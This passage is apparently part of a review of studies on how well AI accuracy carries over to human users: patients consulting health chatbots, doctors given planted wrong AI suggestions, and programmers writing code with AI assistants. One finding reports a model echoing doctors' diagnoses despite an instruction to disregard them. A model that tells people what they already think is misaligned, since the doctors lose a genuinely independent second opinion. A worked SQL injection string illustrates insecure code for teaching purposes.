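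Willingness to follow the advice fell only slightly, from 4.00 for the high-accuracy AI answers to 3.85 for the low-accuracy ones. If real patients behave the same way, they follow a model's mistakes almost as readily as its good advice. Their uptake of errors is therefore already high, which leaves little room for human use to reverse the ranking of models, provided that patients give the model the right information.

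In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told participants that the answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. The labels made little difference overall. Calling the source a doctor raised trust in the high-accuracy AI answers but not in the low-accuracy ones. Labeling an answer as AI-written may therefore be a weak safeguard. All of these ratings came from people with no symptoms and nothing at risk, and the study had no comparison group that didn't receive the answers. The study is evidence of overtrust, but it can't show whether the AI left anyone better or worse off.

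### How often ChatGPT Health missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it on *triage*, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) reported that ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of emergencies, an error called *under-triage*.

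The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as laboratory results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend had offered an opinion such as "it's nothing serious", and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance. This made 16 variants of each of the 60 descriptions, and 960 replies in all. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three of the researchers, all doctors, set the correct levels from clinical guidelines.

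Half of the descriptions had a single correct level. Among these, ChatGPT Health was right in 93.0% of the cases that could wait weeks and 76.9% of those that needed a doctor within two days. It was right much less often at the extremes, in 48.4% of emergencies and 35.2% of the cases that needed only home care. When it was wrong about a home-care case, it usually recommended a routine appointment and never the emergency department.

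The emergency figure, 33 errors in 64 replies, is based on only two patients, one with an asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The replies were to variants of four descriptions of these patients. The asthma patient accounted for 28 of the errors. The diabetic patient accounted for the other 5, an error rate of 16% (5 of 32 replies). The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health recognised them in all 128 replies. Including these would lower the under-triage rate to 17%. Neither the original figure nor the 17% estimates how often the product misses emergencies in practice, because the researchers chose the mix of cases.

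Still, the errors on the asthma patient don't look like slips. He was wheezing and had used his inhaler four times without relief. In the version with measurements, ChatGPT Health noted that his carbon dioxide was slightly raised and called this an early sign that he wasn't "ventilating well". It then played this down, partly because he could still speak in full sentences, and recommended seeing a doctor within two days.

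Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the banner directing suicidal users to a crisis line was unreliable. It appeared in all 16 replies to a man who had thought about taking pills, but in none of the 16 when the same message also included normal laboratory results. They consider this possibly their most serious finding, because users cannot predict when the safeguard will work.

OpenAI rejected the study. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The test did differ from an ordinary chat, because the prompt required the model to answer with one of four letters, using only the information in the message and without asking clarifying questions.

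### Whether the format caused the failures

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested this objection on other models. They first wrote their own asthma scenario and gave it to five models, 25 times requiring a lettered choice and 25 times allowing a free-text answer. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care, the correct answer, in 4 of 25 lettered replies and all 25 free-text replies. Two Gemini models were correct 6 times and 0 times when they had to choose a letter, and both were correct all 25 times in free text. Two Claude models were correct every time in both formats.

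In an early version of the paper, the researchers blamed the format, "not model capability". They then repeated the test with the original 60 descriptions, and the effect reversed. They have since changed the title to include "not only model capability" and withdrawn their general claim that natural conversation restores the models' performance. The table gives the averages for six models in the second test.

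| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable level of care, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original restrictions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The scoring may explain why the most natural format, a patient's wording with a free-text answer, produced the most under-triage, a result that at first seems to weaken OpenAI's case. Two other models assigned each free-text answer to one of the four levels, and every answer they scored as under-triage was placed in the level for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues read the answers, they found that the tested models had typically told the patient to be seen the same day. For the diabetic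 patient without laboratory results, the usual advice was to check glucose and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or could not be checked. No single letter can represent that advice. When given the same message and told to answer with a letter, the tested models chose the emergency department every time.

The format therefore changes the measured rate a great deal, but it doesn't explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. The asthma description with measurements is the clearest case. All six models recommended the emergency department in every run with the original forced-choice prompt. ChatGPT Health under-triaged that patient in 13 of 16 variants, including the one the six models received. The format was the same, so some of the difference must come from the model or the product around it. ChatGPT Health was running on a small model, GPT-5 mini. Fraile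 Navarro and colleagues could not test the product, which was unavailable in Australia, and their results aren't evidence about the crisis banner.

The asthma description without measurements is harder to interpret. Most models failed to recommend the emergency department in any format, which could mean that they share a dangerous blind spot or that the answer marked correct is too strict. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for the cases that ChatGPT Health missed. The doctor who audited the replication disagreed about the asthma patient, and thought it was appropriate and safe to advise him to be seen within 24 to 48 hours. That is one doctor's opinion against three, and all four helped write the papers in dispute. The headline rate still depends heavily on who is right, because this patient accounts for 28 of the 33 errors.

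A follow-up on small open models suggests that a single correction for format is unlikely to work for all models. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave the rewritten cases to three such models. Answering in free text raised accuracy by about 17 points in the smallest model but lowered it by 10 and 7 points in the other two. In either format, they could tell from a model's internal activity whether a case was an emergency while the model was processing the description. This signal was weaker when the model chose a letter, which suggests that the format mainly affects how the model turns its assessment into an answer.

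### What patients would do with the advice

None of these tests involved patients, so they cannot establish how dangerous the advice is in use. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was lenient because real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice, as the Oxford trial found. They therefore expect the product to do no better with real users than with a doctor's clear description. They also cite Shekar and colleagues as evidence that patients act on AI advice whatever its quality, but that study used ratings from people imagining themselves as patients, which cannot establish how real patients act.

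Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a real conversation doesn't end after one message. In their free-text test, 60% of answers made the urgency depend on something the patient was to check or report, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. The advice should change if the patient reports a high glucose reading in the next message. They propose multi-turn tests in which the patient's answers come from a fixed script.

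A script would show whether the model responds correctly to new information, but not whether people supply it. The advice to the diabetic patient is safe if he checks his glucose, or goes to hospital because he can't, but dangerous if he reads "get seen today", feels a little better and waits until morning. A forced letter D would be easier to follow but would send some people to hospital unnecessarily. Choosing between these two styles of advice requires an experiment that records what people decide after reading each.

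Current models also have trouble judging when to ask questions. Hua and colleagues built a benchmark that presents the patient's information in stages, and tested 11 models on it. Even when told to be brief, safe and focused on what to do, the models asked for more information in only 33.5% of the cases where that was the right next step. Usually they recommended some form of care too early instead.

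One example is a user who writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, told the user to sit down and sip water, listed more than a dozen symptoms that would justify calling an ambulance, explained some common causes, and only then asked about the user's own symptoms. Much of this is sensible, but a dizzy person has to find the important part. The reply resembles the mixed answers that confused participants in the Oxford trial. But the benchmark has the same weakness as the free-text scoring in the ChatGPT Health dispute, because another model must reduce each long answer to one of four actions.

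### Trials of chatbots that interview the user

If people don't know what to tell a chatbot, it could ask them questions. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a Google trial with 13,917 Fitbit users, who described their own symptoms between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five chatbots, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. Two asked the standard questions doctors learn for taking a patient's history, and two chose their own questions.

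The researchers measured accuracy among the 1,228 participants who later reported a diagnosis from a doctor or other clinician. A panel of doctors reviewed 517 of these participants' conversations. A chatbot counted as correct if the reported diagnosis was among its five suggestions. The four chatbots that interviewed the user were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that didn't. The interviewing chatbots that asked standard questions were right in 77.5% of cases and those that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbots' lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, though the doctors couldn't ask their own questions or examine anyone.

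This is good evidence, from people with real symptoms, that interviewing helps with the first problem in the Oxford trial, but it doesn't test the later steps. Breda and colleagues measured whether the right condition appeared on the chatbot's list, not whether participants could name it and choose what to do, as the Oxford trial did. A patient can receive a list of five conditions with the right one in fourth place and still stay at home. The accuracy figures also cover only the 9% of participants who reported a diagnosis, and people who see a doctor may have clearer or more serious illnesses than those who don't.

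A second Google trial looked at a safer use, preparing for an appointment. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who studies AI at Harvard Medical School, told Riddle that it is good to use a chatbot just before or after seeing a doctor, but he discourages people from using one to judge an emergency. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that Google offered to 5,960 US adults, comparing two chatbots designed to prepare patients with one that had minimal instructions. Clinicians rated the specialised chatbots' conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient and about equally safe. Their users more often said they felt prepared and knew what to ask. These reports don't establish that their appointments went better, since low-accuracy answers also received high ratings in Shekar's experiments.

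Syfrah reproduces the registry entry for a trial closer to the Oxford design (NCT07250516). Researchers assign members of the public to either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine and ask them to diagnose common illnesses and decide on care. Participants first guess without help, and the researchers compare the results with those of the model alone and with doctors' decisions. This design can distinguish a failure to transfer from a benefit reversal and show how many participants gave up a correct answer after using the chatbot.

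## Doctors who receive wrong suggestions from an AI

In experiments that planted errors in an AI's advice, doctors caught fewer of them than one might hope. But most of the trials that also tested doctors without AI found that using AI improved their diagnoses. A chatbot's accuracy should also drop less when doctors use it than it did with the public in the Oxford trial, because doctors know which details matter and have the training to reject a bad answer.

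### Fifty doctors with GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients. All the doctors could use their ordinary resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use ChatGPT running GPT-4. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Other doctors marked the answers without knowing which group had written them.

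The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. When the researchers themselves entered the cases into GPT-4, using a prompt they had refined beforehand, it scored 92%.

GPT-4's advantage failed to transfer to the doctors who used it, though this result is imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from GPT-4 lowering doctors' scores by 4 points to raising them by 8, so a modest benefit remains possible. The figure for GPT-4 alone is even less precise because it comes from three runs on the same six cases. Its estimated lead over the doctors without AI was 16 points, but the true lead could be anywhere from 2 to 30.

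The marking scheme may also have favoured the model. Doctors who reached the right diagnosis still lost marks if they did not write down the evidence against the alternatives, which a language model can do without running short of time. Some of the 16 points may therefore reflect fuller answers rather than better diagnoses.

Every doctor in the GPT-4 group whose transcript survived had used the chatbot, so a failure to use it doesn't explain the result. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors wrote worse prompts than the researchers did. The scores can't distinguish that explanation from the possibility that the doctors rejected good answers.

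### Errors planted in the advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested how many doctors would act on an AI's wrong advice. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

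Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on a reasoning scale much like Goh's, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The doctors' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a single error, because half of the second group's cases contained none. If that group did as well as the first on the three cases without errors, its top diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the cases with them. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some doctors never saw the errors. Among those who did, the errors would have led to about 41 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 cases with errors. Twenty hours of training clearly didn't make these doctors immune. It may still have helped, but there was no untrained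 group to compare them with.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), specifies ChatGPT-4o for both groups. The trial therefore measures how much doctors adopt the AI's errors. It can't show whether the AI's benefit reverses when doctors use it, because no group worked without AI.

An experiment on breast X-rays produced a much larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. They assigned each image a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

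| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. Only part of the 60-point drop among the inexperienced radiologists is harm from wrong suggestions, since correct suggestions presumably raised the figures in the first column and the two columns come from different mammograms. Again, nobody read the images without suggestions, so there is no baseline. Some errors also matter more than others. BI-RADS categories 1 and 2 both mean no sign of cancer, so confusing them changes little for the patient, but moving a healthy woman from 2 to 4 can lead to a biopsy.

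*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller study that did include unaided readings. Nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, looking for dangerous bulges in the arteries. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

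So a wrong suggestion can leave less experienced readers worse off than no suggestion. The comparison leaves out the scans on which the AI was right, so it doesn't show a benefit reversal for the system as a whole. A hospital deciding whether to use the software would need results for both the scans the AI got right and those it got wrong.

### Trials in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses

Several of Goh's co-authors ran another trial with the same six cases and marking scheme, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). This time they wrote a long system prompt for GPT-4 so that doctors didn't have to work out how to use the chatbot themselves. The prompt made GPT-4 analyse the case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, list where the two disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. Doctors scored 85% on average when the AI gave its opinion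 first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% with ordinary resources alone.

The AI alone scored about as well as in Goh's trial, so a better model is unlikely to explain the gain. But the comparison is imperfect because the 75% comes from the answers that doctors in the second-opinion group gave before they saw the AI's, so those doctors had a second attempt at each case. They were also more used to chatbots than Goh's participants. After they saw the AI's answers, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

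Everett and colleagues also found that the doctors influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI saw them before answering, but only 3% of the time when it answered first. This happened despite an instruction in the prompt to disregard the doctor's view. Testing the model alone can't detect this influence, because the model never sees a doctor's diagnoses. A hospital that relies on such a test when buying an AI for second opinions may get one that partly repeats what its doctors already think.

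*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model and left its natural errors in place. The 97 participants, mostly French kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult kidney disease cases. Those without AI included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases. Those who answered first and then saw GPT-5's suggestion reached 57.5%, while GPT-5 alone was right in 77.1%.

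The remaining gap arose mainly because doctors didn't take good advice. When a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, the doctor corrected it in only 85 of 178 cases. Just 1 of 69 correct first answers turned wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The true rate of error uptake is probably higher than this 1.5%, because the 69 seem to be all the correct first answers, including those where GPT-5 was also right and couldn't have misled the doctor. The net benefit was still large, with 85 answers corrected and one made wrong.

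Before they saw GPT-5's suggestion, doctors in the trial's AI group were right in only 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% in the group that never received one. Chance may account for some of this difference, since the groups were small. But the doctors may also have put less effort into their first answers because they knew they would get help, which would be a form of risk compensation. If so, the AI's benefit is the 20 points by which the AI group's final accuracy exceeded the other group's, not the 32 points by which the AI group improved on its own first answers.

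In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), doctors had to ask for the relevant facts, which written cases include from the start. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by GPT-4o. In about half, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without. The doctor's first choice was right 9 percentage points more often with the assistant, but this difference could have been due to chance. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the authors' affiliations.

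The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations in which doctors could see it, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the error in 29 of those 51 (57%). In the consultations without assistance, the software also generated suggestions but didn't show them, and doctors still matched its errors in 19 of 47 cases (40%). Doctors and the AI evidently make some of the same mistakes independently. Seeing the suggestions therefore accounts for at most the difference of about 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Studies without this comparison probably overestimate how often doctors adopt an AI's errors.

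Doctors did about 8 points worse with the assistant on the easiest quarter of cases, but the method may have produced this apparent benefit reversal. Cusacovich and colleagues defined a case as easy if the unaided doctors mostly got it right, and each case had only about three unaided consultations. Cases where those doctors got lucky would have counted as easy, and any other group would tend to do worse on them. The same problem inflates the 44-point gain on the hardest cases.

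Two larger vignette studies also favour AI help. In *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, access to GPT-4o significantly improved the performance of 249 doctors in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands. A second trial by Qazi's team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, compared 60 doctors trained to use AI who worked with or without a language model. Bentegeac and colleagues report scores of 71.4% with it and 42.6% without. In the planted-error trial, doctors who received bad advice in half of their cases scored 73.3%. This hints that even they did far better than they would have done alone, but nobody has shown that the two trials had similar doctors and cases.

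The evidence from screening is stronger because it comes from real patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, did 44% less reading, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women. In an Italian-led colonoscopy trial, doctors using software that marks suspicious growths found at least one in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without the software.

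Sánchez concludes that AI helps doctors with well-defined detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis. His review includes only one trial of open-ended diagnosis, Goh's, and later trials suggest that AI does help with it. The later trials seem to differ from Goh's in how doctors got the advice. Goh's doctors had to think of their own questions, while in the kidney trial, the Madrid simulation and Everett's experiment, a prompt or program written by somebody else produced the advice. The comparison groups differed too. The Madrid doctors without AI could not look anything up, and the kidney trial gave its control group no competing resource, whereas Goh's control group had Google and UpToDate. Part of the gain in the Madrid and kidney studies may therefore come from having anything to consult. Everett's doctors already had ordinary resources and still gained from AI, so this can't be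 the whole explanation.

### How the AI presents its answer

If presentation matters this much, changing it might help doctors catch the AI's errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They had 101 US radiologists each diagnose 20 difficult cases from scans and short descriptions. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors.

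| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (80% counting all five) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. It was also significantly larger than the gain from the list, by 9.7 points. A benchmark that accepts the right answer anywhere in the list would score both formats at 80%, even though radiologists did much better with step-by-step reasoning.

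Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the model's reasoning helps doctors find and correct its errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, which by itself would improve the radiologists' results. In cases where the formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

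Radiologists adopted a wrong first suggestion from GPT-4 most often when it came in a list of possible diagnoses. Multiplying GPT-4's error rate by the rate at which radiologists adopted its wrong suggestions shows that this happened in at least 22% of cases with the list, compared with about 7% with the bare diagnosis and 6% with step-by-step reasoning. In this experiment, the list seems to have made the wrong diagnosis at the top more convincing, even though a list looks like the cautious choice because doctors are trained to consider several possible diagnoses.

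### Weighting planted errors by a realistic error rate

The software was wrong in half of the cases in the Pakistani trial and in 30% in the mammography experiment, and no hospital would knowingly buy software with error rates that high. Researchers plant this many errors because they would otherwise need far more cases to observe enough of them. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) planted errors in only 12 of 90 chest X-rays (13%) in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*.

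*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in routine care at Kenyan clinics. Software running GPT-4o read clinicians' notes during the visit and commented on them automatically. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of its advice and judged 4.2% to be unsafe or inappropriate. All 1,000 came from cases where the software had raised its most serious alert, so the rate for ordinary advice may differ. The error rate is much higher on hard cases, such as the kidney cases, where GPT-5 missed the diagnosis about 23% of the time.

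The following table shows how often doctors would be right at each rate if they responded to correct and wrong suggestions as they did in the planted-error experiment. The 61.7% is the estimate for flawed cases derived above.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong | As tested | 4% of advice wrong | 23% of advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors in Pakistan, top diagnosis | 90.5% | 61.7% | 76.1% | 89.3% | 83.9% |
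| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% | 77.3% | 65.9% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% | 80.8% | 73.8% |

The objection is largely right about routine use. At an error rate of 4%, wrong advice lowers accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points compared with flawless advice. At 23%, the inexperienced radiologists would still lose about 14 points.

Whether the AI is worth using depends on how well the doctors would do alone. It helps overall as long as its error rate is below

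(accuracy with right advice − accuracy alone) / (accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice)

Suppose the inexperienced radiologists would rate 70% of mammograms correctly without suggestions. The AI would then improve their accuracy if it was wrong less than about 16% of the time. If they would rate 75% correctly without suggestions, that limit falls to about 8%. The experiment didn't measure their accuracy without suggestions, so we can't tell from it whether a real system would raise or lower their accuracy.

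This calculation assumes that doctors catch the same share of the AI's errors when errors are rare. They may well catch a smaller share, as the formal model in the hiring case predicts. But even if the AI were wrong in 4% of cases and the inexperienced radiologists missed every error, their accuracy would fall only to 76.5%.

Real errors also occur in different kinds of cases from planted ones. An experimenter can plant a mistake in a case that most doctors would get right, whereas a model tends to err on confusing cases, which the Madrid simulation suggests doctors often get wrong without help. This is probably why the Madrid assistant raised accuracy despite being wrong in 36% of consultations, more often than the supposed AI in the mammography experiment. But averages treat all errors alike, and a 4% error rate would be unacceptable if most of those errors were missed cancers.

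In the Kenyan clinics, clinicians' failure to follow good advice was a bigger problem than their following bad advice. The experts rated 918 of the 1,000 pieces of advice as safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 195 in full and ignored 232. The experts judged the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases, at least 634 of which must have involved advice they had rated as safe and appropriate.

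The trial covered 9,347 patients, most of whom saw clinical officers with a three-year diploma rather than doctors. Clinicians who had the AI wrote better notes and treatment plans. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and it favoured the AI after adjustment for clinic and clinician. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. So far, the improvement has not transferred to patients' health, though the trial may have missed a small benefit because so few treatments failed in either group.

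## Programmers writing security-sensitive code with an AI assistant

A security flaw can go unnoticed for years because the program works normally until someone attacks it, so programmers get little feedback about which of an AI assistant's suggestions were unsafe. User studies disagree about whether assistants make code less secure. The best-known study found that people wrote less secure code with an assistant, another from the same period found almost no effect, and two newer ones found no significant difference.

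### How often models write insecure code on their own

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each stopping where an obvious continuation could create a known type of security flaw. They asked Copilot for up to 25 continuations of each, then checked the completed programs for that flaw with a scanning tool or by hand. About 40% of the 1,689 completed programs were vulnerable.

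That figure applies to situations the researchers chose because they were risky. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) cites a test on ordinary programming exercises, where a scanner found certain weaknesses in only about 2% of Copilot's answers. Pearce and colleagues also didn't check whether the programs did what the prompt asked, so a useless program could count as safe.

Newer benchmarks test whether code is secure as well as whether it works, which matters because users usually notice when a program doesn't work but not when it is insecure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports results for the strongest models of October 2026. The best closed models (those with private weights) wrote code that was both working and secure in 73–75% of tasks on CWEval, a benchmark of short functions. The rate was 56–59% on BaxBench, which asks for the server side of a web application. SusVibes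 gives coding agents feature requests from real software projects, and leading models' pass rates there were 38 to 44 percentage points higher on functional tests than on security tests. An agent's program can therefore easily pass every test its user thinks of and still be open to attack.

*Specification Before Generation* (2026) cites a less encouraging result from Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools. Across more than 100 models released over four years, generated code passed Veracode's security tests 56% of the time, and the pass rate barely improved over that period. This average includes many weak models, and some models did better.

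Security scores can also mislead when they leave out broken programs. *SoK* (2026) describes a technique that achieved the highest share of secure programs among those that worked, but often by breaking programs that had worked before. The number of programs that both worked and were secure didn't change significantly. Similarly, a model that completes only the easy tasks may look safer than one that also attempts the hard ones. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), which tests six models as coding agents, therefore also compares them on only the 271 tasks that all six completed.

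### Less secure code with more confidence

For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues recruited 47 people, 85% of them university students and the rest professional programmers. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant running OpenAI's codex-davinci-002 model and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours to solve six short problems, which the researchers told them were security-related. The researchers later dropped one problem because its wording was too vague.

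The table shows how many participants gave a fully secure answer to each of the other five.

| Task | Language | Secure with AI | Secure without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number as text with commas | C | 21% | 14% |

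The group with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, some of its secure answers solved an easier problem than the one set, for example by leaving out the commas. The group didn't make up for this by writing more working code. On the encryption task, 67% of participants with the assistant wrote a correct program, compared with 79% of those without it.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the abstract's phrase "significantly less secure code" suggests. The control group had 14 people, so each person counts for seven percentage points. On the signing task, the difference is between 1 of 33 people with the assistant and 3 of 14 without it. When Perry and colleagues adjusted for participants' backgrounds and pooled all five tasks, the effect of the assistant fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). No single task's result met the stricter threshold they set for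 multiple comparisons.

One of the paper's most striking figures is doubtful. According to the text, 36% of the AI group wrote database code open to an attack called SQL injection, compared with 7% of the control group. But the paper's breakdown of the answers puts 21% of the control group in the insecure category, which is defined by that same vulnerability. If 21% is right, the difference on this measure is not statistically significant.

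In Perry's study, people did worse with the assistant than without it. This would be a benefit reversal if the model had done well alone, but Pearce and colleagues had already shown that Copilot, which ran on a Codex model, did badly on security. Perry's study therefore makes a bad model-level result look worse.

### How an accepted suggestion becomes a flaw

The database task shows how someone can accept a dangerous suggestion without noticing anything wrong. To add a student, a program sends the database a command in a language called SQL. For a 20-year-old named Ada, the command might be:

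`INSERT INTO STUDENTS VALUES ('Ada', 20)`

The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. The assistant often suggested building this command by pasting whatever the user typed between the quotation marks. That works for Ada. But suppose an attacker types this into the box for the name:

`Ada', 20); DROP TABLE STUDENTS; --`

The quotation mark after "Ada" ends the name early, so the database treats the text after it as instructions. If the database accepts several commands at once, it adds Ada and then deletes the table of students. The two dashes make it ignore the rest of the original command. Attackers can use the same trick to read data they shouldn't see.

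The usual protection is a prepared statement, which sends the command and the name to the database separately, so nothing in the name can act as an instruction. It takes about as much code as the unsafe version. One participant in Perry's study asked the assistant for a function to add a student, received one that pasted the name into the command, and copied it into the answer. Testing it with a few ordinary names would not have revealed the problem.

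### Trust and prompting

On every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. Participants who wrote insecure encryption code rated its security at 3.5 on average if they had the assistant and 2.0 if they didn't, though the second average comes from only two people.

In the AI group, people who wrote secure code trusted the assistant less. On the file task, trust ratings averaged 1.5 among those with secure answers and 4.0 among those with insecure answers. This is consistent with overtrust, but it doesn't show that trust caused the flaws. Skilled programmers may write secure code and also trust the assistant less because they recognise its bad suggestions.

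Other measures are consistent with skill playing a part. On the database task, participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs directly, while those with experience copied 7%. Of all the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced.

Participants also tended to get safer code when they gave the assistant more structure, for instance by writing the first line of a function or supplying smaller functions for it to build on. Using the assistant's last output as the next prompt was common among accepted answers but much rarer among the secure ones. This practice can carry a flaw in the first output through each round. Only 1% of prompts mentioned security or safety.

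Perry and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference. People who solved the file task securely either already knew the right technique or found it by searching the web, and those with an assistant may have searched less. For the signing task, the assistant often chose libraries whose documentation warns that they are insecure, but people who accept the code have no reason to open the documentation. The assistant may have harmed even people who didn't think especially highly of it, by replacing a better source of information.

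### A much smaller effect in C

Sandoval and colleagues gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which small mistakes in managing memory often create serious vulnerabilities. As they typed, half the students saw suggestions in grey from code-cushman-001, a smaller Codex model. Three of the researchers then read every program together without knowing which group had written it.

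They tested whether they could rule out an increase of more than 10% in severe bugs per line of code, a margin borrowed from medical trials. They could rule it out for functions that compiled into a runnable program (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed basic tests (p = 0.06), although the assisted group averaged 22% fewer severe bugs per line in the latter.

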